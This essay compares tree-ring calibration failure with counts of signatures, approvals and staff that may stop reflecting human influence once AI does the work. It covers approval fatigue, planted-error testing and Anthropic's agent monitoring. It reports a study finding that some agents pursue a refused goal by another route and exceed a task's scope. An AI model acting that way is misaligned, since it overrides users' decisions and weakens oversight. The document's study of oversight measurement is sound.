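| German beeches | A new influence, probably nitrogen and forest management | Recent summers look too wet, or the medieval drought disappears | Weather records and forest plots |
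| Alpine shrubs | Unknown | No usable temperature signal after 1990 | Weather station |
| Northern conifers | Several causes, depending on the site | Recent warming too small | Thermometer records |

The type of failure determines how much of the older record researchers can save. In Greenland, nothing was wrong with the ice, so researchers could correct the whole record with a better slope. The new slope has to come from the period it will be applied to, since the borehole gave different slopes for different periods.

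A new influence such as nitrogen pollution doesn't affect medieval wood, so researchers can either estimate the influence and remove it from the modern record, as they did with the beeches, or calibrate on the years before it began.

Calibration is harder to repair when a proxy has passed a limit. If a tree grows best at one temperature and less above or below it, the same ring width can correspond to two different summer temperatures. The curve fitted to the Yukon spruces peaks at 11.3 °C and gives the same ring width for summers of 10.3 °C and 12.3 °C. No recalibration can tell these summers apart from ring width alone, and any medieval summer that was warm enough would be ambiguous in the same way.

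The northern conifers include examples of all three. At the northern sites in the Rocky Mountains, much of the gap came from comparing tree rings with temperatures from the wrong months and from sampling too far below the treeline, which resembles the Greenland mistake. Dimmer sunlight would be a new influence, like nitrogen. Drought on the Thelon River and in the southern Rockies looks more like a case of trees passing a limit. The shrubs could belong to either of the last two groups. Thawing ground would be a new influence, but if temperature no longer restricts their growth, they have passed a limit.

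Researchers could detect the problems in the conifers and shrubs with thermometer records because those problems arose while people were measuring the weather. The Greenland error concerned a time long before thermometers, and researchers found it only because the ice was still colder from that period. Borehole temperatures are much less useful for checking individual medieval summers because, according to Cuffey and Clow, they resolve only averages over centuries for the last few thousand years, and over tens of thousands of years for ice 40,000 years old.

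## Do staffing and signature counts still measure human influence once AI does the work?

No instrument measures human influence, meaning how much people's judgments and decisions change the outcome. Organisations and regulators instead count things that usually go with it, such as the people assigned to a task, the signatures on a set of decisions, or each employee's output. These counts became useful proxies when people had to do the work. Now that AI can do much of it, a count may stay level while human influence shrinks.

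### Proposed indicators of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. It says all three serve people fairly well today both because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought. Consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and a government funded by taxes on that work needs its citizens to be productive and cooperative.

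Companies and governments have always depended on people's labour, so this dependence is easy to overlook. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI replaced most of that labour, companies and governments would be under less pressure to serve people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

To detect such a change early, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several kinds of indicator.

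| System | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP, with a separate share for AI; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; the amount AI systems spend without supervision; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture is passed on; AI's ability to persuade and move people |
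| State | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy and security; whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track spillovers between the systems, such as the use of AI in lobbying. But they acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point for checking an indicator. Tree-ring researchers discovered divergence because they had thermometer records, and nothing comparable exists for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

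Several of the indicators depend on knowing who made a decision, which signatures can misrepresent. If a bank's software chooses which loans to grant and a manager signs each one, the bank's records will show that the manager decided. The measured fraction of decisions made mainly by AI will then be zero, even if the manager has never disagreed with the software.

Labour's share of income avoids this problem, but it measures what people earn, and a company can pay people to approve work they had no part in. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy could look healthy by traditional measures while less and less of its activity followed human preferences.

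### The chain from presence to influence

A signature on a decision is meant to show that somebody was present, looked at the case, formed their own judgement, and could change the result if they disagreed. Counting staff or signatures only confirms that somebody was present.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list, which Sterz and colleagues drew up for people who oversee AI. An effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The list does not include presence, although that is the easiest thing to count.

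Written rules and research often leave the other links vague. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models. They found that researchers call for human oversight without saying who should review, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. Technical researchers measure errors and bias, but governance researchers don't measure oversight or what happens when someone seeks redress.

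For a long time, nobody needed to spell out how a signature reflected human influence. A loan officer who wrote an assessment by hand had to read the borrower's file, and usually formed an opinion along the way. If the officer changed their mind, the assessment changed, because no other version existed. Each signature followed an hour's work, and one person could only get through so many files, so the number of signatures gave some indication of the time spent on each. Skipping a step would have left the work undone, and somebody would have noticed.

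AI removes this safeguard by delivering the assessment already written. Law or company policy may still require a person to sign, so someone is still present, but the work is finished whether or not they read it. Judging it independently is also harder, because people are more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own (anchoring). The signer may still be able to change the result, but that now takes more effort than accepting it.

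The links multiply, so moderate damage to several of them can remove most of the influence. The table follows 1,000 invented loan decisions.

| | People write the assessments | AI writes them, people sign |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by a person | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The signer looked at the case | 900 | 300 |
| The signer also formed their own judgement | 720 | 120 |
| The signer could also have changed the result | 648 | 96 |

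The number of signatures is the same in both columns, but the number of decisions open to human influence falls by 85%. All cases count equally in this example, though a person who reads the 300 most doubtful files may influence the outcome more than one who reads 900 at random.

Human checking can suffer under time pressure. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

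### Signatures without reading

Even without AI, people can sign documents they haven't checked. In 2010, American homeowners learned that mortgage companies had been repossessing homes based on documents that nobody had properly checked. In many states a lender must go to court to foreclose, and an employee of the lender swears from personal knowledge that the borrower owes the stated sum and has stopped paying. The press called the employees who signed these statements in bulk "robo-signers".

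The best-known was Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, who testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Working on nothing else for 21 eight-hour days, he would have had about a minute for each. He admitted that he did not personally check much of what the sworn statements said, and that he signed them away from the notary who certified his oath.

GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders paused foreclosures soon afterwards. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document-processing company DocX, went to prison for five years over a scheme that produced more than a million documents with forged signatures or false notarisations.

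The lenders argued that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. This was probably true, so careful reading would not have changed most outcomes. But the courts required sworn statements to protect borrowers in the other cases, where the sum was wrong or the lender did not own the loan. In those cases the signature offered almost no protection, even though a count would have shown that every statement was signed.

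Doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed decisions that software had prepared, as ProPublica reported in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The software compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered a given test or treatment acceptable. Claims that didn't match went into batches for a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

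That adds up to about 100 hours for all the doctors combined. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. ProPublica reported that one doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in one month and that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. The doctors had full authority to overrule the software, but they could not use that authority on claims they had not read.

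Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system was simple sorting software and not AI, that it covered routine, low-cost tests, and that nobody lost care because the review took place after treatment. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action to continue. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed clinician, not an algorithm alone, to make decisions about medical necessity. Such a rule makes a doctor responsible for the decision, but if regulators check only for the doctor's signature, a 1.2-second review would pass.

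The signatures in both cases looked normal, and the cases came to light because somebody found out how much time each signature had taken. That evidence came from testimony at GMAC and from internal records at Cigna.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

The same question now comes up many times a day for people who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents ask the user for permission before risky steps. Each approval is a small signature that the company that makes the agent can count.

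Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether a user is paying attention. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user refuses those 10 and another 20 that would be harmless but unhelpful. A careless user refuses 30 at random and will probably miss all 10. Both users approve 97%. Ring width in the Yukon spruces had the same defect as a measure of temperature, since the trees formed equally wide rings in summers two degrees apart.

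Better evidence comes from a test with dangerous commands. The software blog Hyrax describes it using Anthropic's figures. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), and an automatic classifier, a separate program that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

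The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who work through more than 50 prompts may also differ from those who stop sooner. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it has made approval by classifier the default on several plans and reports that business customers who use this mode produce about 25% more code changes. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% is so low that the approvals in this test are very weak evidence that a person had judged the command.

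People approve actions without judging them for several reasons. Some switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide. For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script with a routine name without saying what it will do to the user's files, so a user who reads the request still has no basis for a judgement. These are all reports of things going wrong, so they cannot show how often approvals fail.

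Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, reports that when a user refuses a request, agents look for another way to reach the goal. This is often what the user wants, such as when the agent can finish the task without reading a private file. But if the user objected to the goal itself and not just the step, the agent is still pursuing something the user rejected. According to the same study, repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent.

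Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this results from how companies design agents. Users have to do their own work while also monitoring the agent for safety problems, and its plans, commands and intermediate results arrive faster than anybody can read them. Experienced developers cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, because companies commonly train AI on human feedback. If they treat careless approvals as signs of satisfaction, the training could reinforce behaviour that nobody checked.

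People do seem to pay attention to plans. The Hyrax account also reports, from Anthropic's data, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Plans are few, and each is a page of text about what the user wants. So the same people who approve 97% of single steps often change the direction of the whole task, and an indicator based on step approvals would miss most of this influence.

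### Output per developer

Software companies often measure output by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the product. The number of finished pull requests used to be a good indicator of how much work a team had done. It also indicated human influence over the product, because a person had written each change and, in most companies, another person had read it.

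In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company met the target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written code.

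| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed at all | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The fourth row shows approvals without comment, the kind of review closest to a bare signature. Their share stayed level while written comments roughly halved and the total number of pull requests tripled, so a manager who tracked only that share would have seen no change.

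Human effort on reviews did not collapse, however. The company had about 3.1 times as many pull requests, and its staff commented on about half as large a share of them, so they commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. The number of reviewers had grown by half, so each commented about as often as they used to. The median reviewer likewise held steady at about three commented reviews a month while their silent approvals doubled, as the company spread reviewers' fixed amount of attention over far more code.

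Output can also rise because people chase the target. He and colleagues looked for signs of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers had not split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Some of the doubling reflects company-wide trends, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. The count of pull requests therefore seems to have lost its old meaning mainly because AI took over the writing, which can happen even when nobody games the numbers.

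None of this measures human influence directly. The developers still decided which features to build, and the added pull requests included proportionally more features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. He and colleagues found that pull requests with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure would miss slower damage. The company had unlimited AI budgets and its leaders pushed hard for AI use, so the shift may have gone further there than elsewhere.

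A similar pattern appears in public code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. Where they detected no use of AI, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests, the same as in early 2024. But human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate, and to 36% where they did detect AI. They can detect AI only when developers leave traces of it, so the pull requests with no detected use include some AI-written code.

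Here the review rate stayed level while reviewers paid less attention, as happened with signatures at GMAC. The evidence is weaker than at GMAC because comments per line are themselves a proxy. Regular contributors' code submissions rose by a median of 183%, and long stretches of simple code may need few comments. Automatic reviewers may also now catch small errors that people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a falling comment rate does not prove poor understanding, nor a steady one good understanding.

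Neither team traced the extra code through to the software's users, and He and colleagues say their checks do not show what the added code is worth. If a company's pull requests doubled while its software releases rose by only a tenth, anyone who used pull requests to estimate finished software would greatly overestimate its growth.

It is less clear what such a gap would mean for human influence. People may still control the slow steps between writing code and releasing it, such as deciding what is worth finishing, fitting the parts together and taking responsibility for the result. In that case, the gap would show where human judgement still matters. Another possibility is that much of the extra code had little value. A count of releases cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it would have the same weakness as the count of pull requests if companies began to let AI decide when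 software was ready.

### Screeners who resisted a faulty score

People do not always follow a machine's recommendation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

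For some time, a software fault fed wrong information into the scores, often zeros where the records held other values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. This was a rare opportunity, since researchers could not ethically give false scores to people deciding about children's safety.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Among cases that the correct score would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But they did not always follow it, investigating 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others.

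Later events suggest that the workers were right to depart from the score. The county went on to open a case for the family after more than half of the investigations in that middle range where the score was too low, and after 15% of the others in that range.

The workers may not have noticed the fault. They may have listened to the call, read the records and reached a view that happened to agree with the score the system should have shown. That agreement is a sign of independent judgement, and it is stronger evidence of human influence than any count of hotline staff. The evidence is limited, though, because the workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked cases and most of the errors were small.

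The design of the work probably helped. The workers heard the calls themselves and had the access and time to check the underlying records, so they did not depend on the system for information. All of them had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Mitchell and colleagues give a reason for doubt that goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work in 1983. Operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are less ready when it fails.

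The hotline result comes from something like a calibration period, when reviewers still got their skills from doing the work. Applying it to reviewers who have only ever approved a machine's output assumes that they will respond to errors in the same way, which is a version of the uniformitarian assumption.

At GMAC and Cigna, signing meant agreeing, and it took less effort than objecting. At the Allegheny County hotline, a worker could accept a mandatory investigation without asking anyone and needed a supervisor's approval only to reject it, so a count of those approvals would have recorded real disagreements with the machine. A signature required to depart from the default is probably a better proxy for influence than one that accepts it, although making disagreement harder will also discourage some of it.

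### A few people directing many agents

Staffing counts can also understate human influence. If one engineer sets the goals for a hundred agents, a headcount shows one person where there used to be a team, but that engineer may shape more of the result than any member of the old team did. Managers have always had influence through other people's work, and counting only what they produce themselves would miss it.

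There is some evidence that AI widens the reach of people who give directions. In the company that He and colleagues studied, managers made about 86% more pull requests after they adopted AI, the largest proportional gain of any group, probably because many had been writing little code before. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four agent sessions at once and checking in when needed, but going back to approving each step himself when the work touches other teams. The story advertises Anthropic's own product, so it is weak evidence of how people usually work, but it is sensible for him to pay closest attention where a mistake would affect others.

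Much depends on how the few people direct the many agents. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that under the definition used, a person gives a high-level request, supervises, corrects the course and approves the result, but does not have to understand it. They also quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describing a later stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception".

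A person who steers by intent controls only what they thought to specify. The agents decide the rest, and whether that matters depends on the task. An engineer who asks for a faster database query and tests the speed has probably decided everything important, but one who asks for a fair way to rank job applicants has left the agent to decide what counts as fair, which is the hard part. Monitoring by exception limits a person's control in a similar way, because they see only the problems that a system flags.

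According to *Let the Agent Do It*, agents can respect every permission boundary and still exceed the scope of the task. When that happens, the person's stated intent did not fully determine the outcome, even though the log would show no violations. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and added that researchers increasingly depend on the models even to perceive the world. Someone in that position still gives the instructions but relies on the agents to find out whether they were followed.

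Total influence also does not capture how many people share it. A hundred employees can refuse an order, go on strike or tell a newspaper what they have seen, and these forms of human influence disappear when agents replace the employees. Kulveit and colleagues mention the loss of bargaining power among workers and unions, and they note that much of the existing debate concerns power concentrating in a small group. If one person directs a hundred agents, human influence over the work may be as strong as ever, but only one human has it. A falling headcount therefore exaggerates the loss of total human influence over the work, but it measures quite well the loss of influence shared among many people.

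## How could a loss of calibration be noticed in indicators of human influence?

The comparison between tree rings and signature counts is an argument by analogy. Nobody has shown that staffing and signature counts have diverged from human influence, though known cases of empty signatures make the idea plausible.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Both kinds of indicator became informative under conditions that later changed. Tree rings tracked temperature when cold limited the trees' growth, and signatures were evidence of human influence when somebody had to do the work before signing.

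With both tree rings and signatures, the change people want to track can also break the indicator. Some northern trees ran short of water because summers had warmed, so their rings recorded the warming less well. AI can likewise remove the judgement behind a signature without removing the signature. Pollution, another cause of divergence, would have dimmed the sunlight and slowed tree growth even if temperatures had never risen. Signature counts are more like the drought-stressed trees, whose error is harder to correct for because it grows with the change being measured.

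The comparison with tree rings fails in an important way, because there is no equivalent of the thermometer record for influence. An organisation can plot its signatures for 20 years and see a level line, but it has no second line to compare it with. Nobody calibrated signatures against influence in the past either. Some of these counts may have been poor indicators long before AI, as the mortgage industry's were.

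Climate researchers can't go back and measure the temperature in the summer of 1300. But the doubt about signatures as an indicator of human influence concerns the present, so organisations can still examine the decisions, question the reviewers and run experiments.

### Goodhart's law

People change their behaviour when an organisation counts it, whereas trees don't grow differently because somebody plans to measure them. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975. He observed that seemingly reliable relationships between money and the rest of the economy broke down once the authorities tried to use them for control.

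Goodhart's law describes a different problem from divergence. A count can lose its meaning even when nobody is trying to raise it, as mostly seems to have happened with the pull requests once AI wrote the code. Under Goodhart's law, a measure fails because people target it, and recalibrating once doesn't fix this because people then adjust to the new measure.

Suppose a regulator worries that reviewers are approving everything, and requires them to overturn at least 4% of a machine's recommendations. The machine is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so they have good reason to overturn only 0.8%. To reach 4%, they must also overturn 3.2% of recommendations that were right. In 10,000 decisions they would correct 80 errors and create 320 new ones. The overturn rate would look healthy, but the decisions would contain more errors than if nobody had reviewed them.

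Pressure can also lead reviewers to raise fewer objections. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generates more code. Wherever review is the slowest step, managers will be tempted to reward reviewers for speed, and the number of completed reviews can then rise because each one gets less attention.

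Any indicator can be gamed, but a test with hidden errors is harder to game than a signature count. Reviewers can raise a signature count most easily by signing without reading, but the easiest way to do well on the test is to look for errors, which they are supposed to do anyway.

### One override rate, two explanations

The override rate, the share of a machine's recommendations that a human reviewer changes, seems better than a signature count because every override is a decision that a person altered. But it depends on both the machine and the reviewer. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, and the reviewer never overturns a correct recommendation, then

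override rate = e × c.

Suppose a lender's software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so the override rate is 4%. If the rate falls to 0.8% some years later, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention.

| | At first | Later, if the machine improved | Later, if the reviewers stopped paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 5% | 1% | 5% |
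| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Override rate | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Errors that get through, per 10,000 decisions | 100 | 20 | 420 |
| Expected catches out of 50 planted errors | 40 | 40 | 8 |

The last two columns have the same override rate, but 21 times as many errors get through in one as in the other. Collecting more overrides won't help, because one equation can't determine both the machine's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. An intermediate case is also possible, with a machine that is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers who catch 40% of its errors.

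Real reviewers also overturn some correct recommendations, which makes the override rate even harder to interpret. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers overturn 0.5% of its correct recommendations, an override rate of 0.8% means they are catching only about 6.5% of the errors.

### Planted errors

Planting known errors among the cases under review measures c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, separately. The lender in the example could slip 50 wrong recommendations into the reviewers' queue and count how many they overturn. Dividing the override rate on ordinary cases by c gives the machine's error rate, which is 0.8% / 0.80 = 1% if the reviewers are attentive and 0.8% / 0.16 = 5% if they are not.

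With even ten planted errors, the lender could tell these two explanations apart about 99 times in 100, but precise estimates would require more. If reviewers catch 8 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 29%, so the machine's error rate could be between 3% and 10%. To detect a decline from 80% to 70%, the lender would need about 300 planted errors in each period.

Airports have used this method for more than 20 years. Nearly all the bags that screeners see on X-ray are harmless, so a screener who never looked at the screen could have the same record for months as one who looked carefully. The screening software sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software reveals that the image was false and records a catch. If the screener lets the bag through, the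 software records a miss.

The false images also keep screeners alert, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A better machine at the lender would likewise make errors rarer, so reviewers who used to catch 80% of them may catch fewer without being any less careful. Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because reviewers who know that some errors are planted will probably do better than reviewers in an organisation that plants none.

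A good score on planted errors shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had got mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, and not only how well screeners read X-ray images. Similarly, a lender might plant wrong sums, which reviewers catch easily, when the software's real fault is a slight bias against one district. Errors later found through complaints and appeals make better test material, because the software actually made them.

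The lender also has to remove the planted errors before they affect anyone. That is easy if a loan decision can wait a day, but not at a child abuse hotline like Allegheny County's.

### Skipping review at random

Planted errors test only whether reviewers notice mistakes. To find out whether review helps the people affected, an organisation can let a random selection of recommendations take effect without review and compare the results with those of reviewed cases. Because the selection is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

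In the lender's case, an audit months later would find the following error rates.

| | Error rate without review | Error rate with review |
|---|---|---|
| The machine improved | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| The reviewers stopped paying attention | 5.0% | 4.2% |

Review removes 0.8 percentage points of error in both rows, the same as the override rate, because each override in this example corrects one error. The rows differ in their error rate without review. If reviewers often overturned correct recommendations, the benefit would be smaller than the override rate, or even negative, and the override rate alone would not show this.

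Detecting the benefit reliably with this method would take about 1,500 decisions in each group if the machine had improved, and about 11,000 if it had not. The method also requires finding out later which decisions were wrong, which is hard for a refused loan because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the organisation can keep the existing reviewer on every case and add a second, independent reviewer to a random selection.

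Comparing outcomes can also reveal when people's corrections have little effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and gave feedback on the assistant's behavior. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback first, and used it to update the assistant only once, although a count of the tutors' reviews would have risen every week. The tutors felt unsure whether their work mattered, and redesigning the interface did not change this. The researchers also argue that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

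### Hiding the machine's answer

The closest equivalent to a thermometer reading is a detailed study of a few decisions. An organisation can take a random sample of cases and ask some reviewers to decide each one from the original records without seeing the machine's recommendation, while other reviewers see it as usual. Suppose the machine recommends refusing 100 loans. Reviewers who can't see the recommendation refuse 85 of them, while those who can see it refuse 99. Seeing the recommendation has reduced the number of disagreements with the machine from 15 to 1.

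That figure measures how strongly the machine influences the reviewers, but not whether the influence is bad. The machine may be using information they don't have, so somebody still has to find out which answers were right. Checking is slow, but a random sample of 400 decisions is enough to estimate the share that were right to within about five percentage points, whether the organisation makes 10,000 decisions a year or 10 million. Checking also gives reviewers practice at deciding cases for themselves.

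Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to release arrested people before trial received a computer-generated risk score only in randomly chosen cases. Overall, the score made little difference to the judge's decisions. The judge may have decided independently of the score, or the score may have contained no information the judge lacked.

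### Tracking the indicators over time

Tree-ring researchers use moving windows to find when a relation changed, and an organisation can do the same by tracking how many planted errors its reviewers catch. Monthly results will produce some false alarms. If reviewers have a constant 80% chance of catching each error and the organisation plants 20 a month, they will catch 13 or fewer about one month in 12 by chance. A six-month window is steadier but slower to show a real change, and a single bad month will lower its average for half a year.

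The record should start before AI takes over the work. Researchers could recognise the divergence because they had decades of earlier records in which tree rings and thermometers agreed. An organisation that first tests its reviewers with planted errors two years after its staff stopped writing assessments will not know what an attentive reviewer used to catch. Organisations should also report results separately for reviewers who learned the job by doing it and those who have only checked a machine's work, since one group may have skills the other lacks.

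Slow drift is harder to notice than sudden mistakes. In the northern density network, rings still distinguished warm summers from cool ones but missed much of the long-term warming. A reviewer may likewise catch every odd recommendation but not notice that the software has become slightly stricter each month, because each case looks normal beside the one before. One defence is to mix old cases from a fixed set with agreed answers into the queue every month. If reviewers begin to accept refusals in these cases that they would have rejected three years earlier, their standards have shifted along with the software's.

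Several indicators with different weaknesses are more useful than one, and together they can help explain a failure. Suppose reviewers catch 16% of planted errors. If they spend two seconds on each case, they aren't reading. If they spend ten minutes, they more likely lack the information or training to spot the errors. If they catch most planted errors but outcomes are no better with review than without it, something is probably stopping their corrections from taking effect. More indicators from the same log file don't help in this way because they would share any fault in the log, just as 15 reconstructions from the same nine sets of ring widths would share any fault in the rings.

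Organisations should also publish the periods in which an indicator failed. If the catch rate collapses after a company switches to AI-written assessments, the company may want to report a different figure. It can do so honestly if it shows both figures and the date of the change. Replacing one with the other without saying so would repeat the mistake of the 1999 climate graph, which dropped tree-ring data after 1960.

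### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Some companies and researchers have begun to measure human involvement more directly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rates its own AI research and development on a scale created by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. AL4 is the supervised level that Anthropic calls "leads".

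Anthropic rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26% of it in August, up from under 1% in February 2026. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5.

The index gives more information about who did the work than a headcount would. But Anthropic used its own models as raters, and BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A change in the rater could look like a change in the work, much as joining two laboratories' density measurements could create a false step in a tree-ring record. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample of the records and by re-rating February's records with the rater used for August.

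A rise in AI's share also doesn't necessarily mean that people are leading less. Suppose the index counted tasks, and in February people led 99 of 100. If AI then made it practical to do 34 extra tasks that nobody would have attempted before, and led all of them, its share would rise to 35 of 134, or 26%, while people still led the same 99 tasks.

The label "leads" also leaves out how well the person supervises, which matters most for human influence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for both the extent of automation and its effects on oversight. One is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on things such as computers instead of people. Accountants can calculate it without relying on an AI's judgment, although a rise in chip prices would also change it.

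### One block in 47,000

Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. That month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

This is the override problem at a much larger scale. The rate could be low because the agents almost never try anything harmful or because the monitor misses most of what they try. If the monitor caught 89% of harmful actions, as the Claude Code classifier did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, about one action in 42,000 would be harmful. If it caught only 13.6%, as the human testers did, about one in 6,400 would be. Planting harmful actions would show which estimate is closer.

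A second system reviews transcripts of this activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person. BusinessToday gives the flagged share as one to two per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this route. Human influence over the rest depends on the instructions people gave beforehand and on how well they designed the monitors.

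### Checking the company from outside

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that development was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, which is broadly consistent with an index in which AI leads about a quarter of the work.

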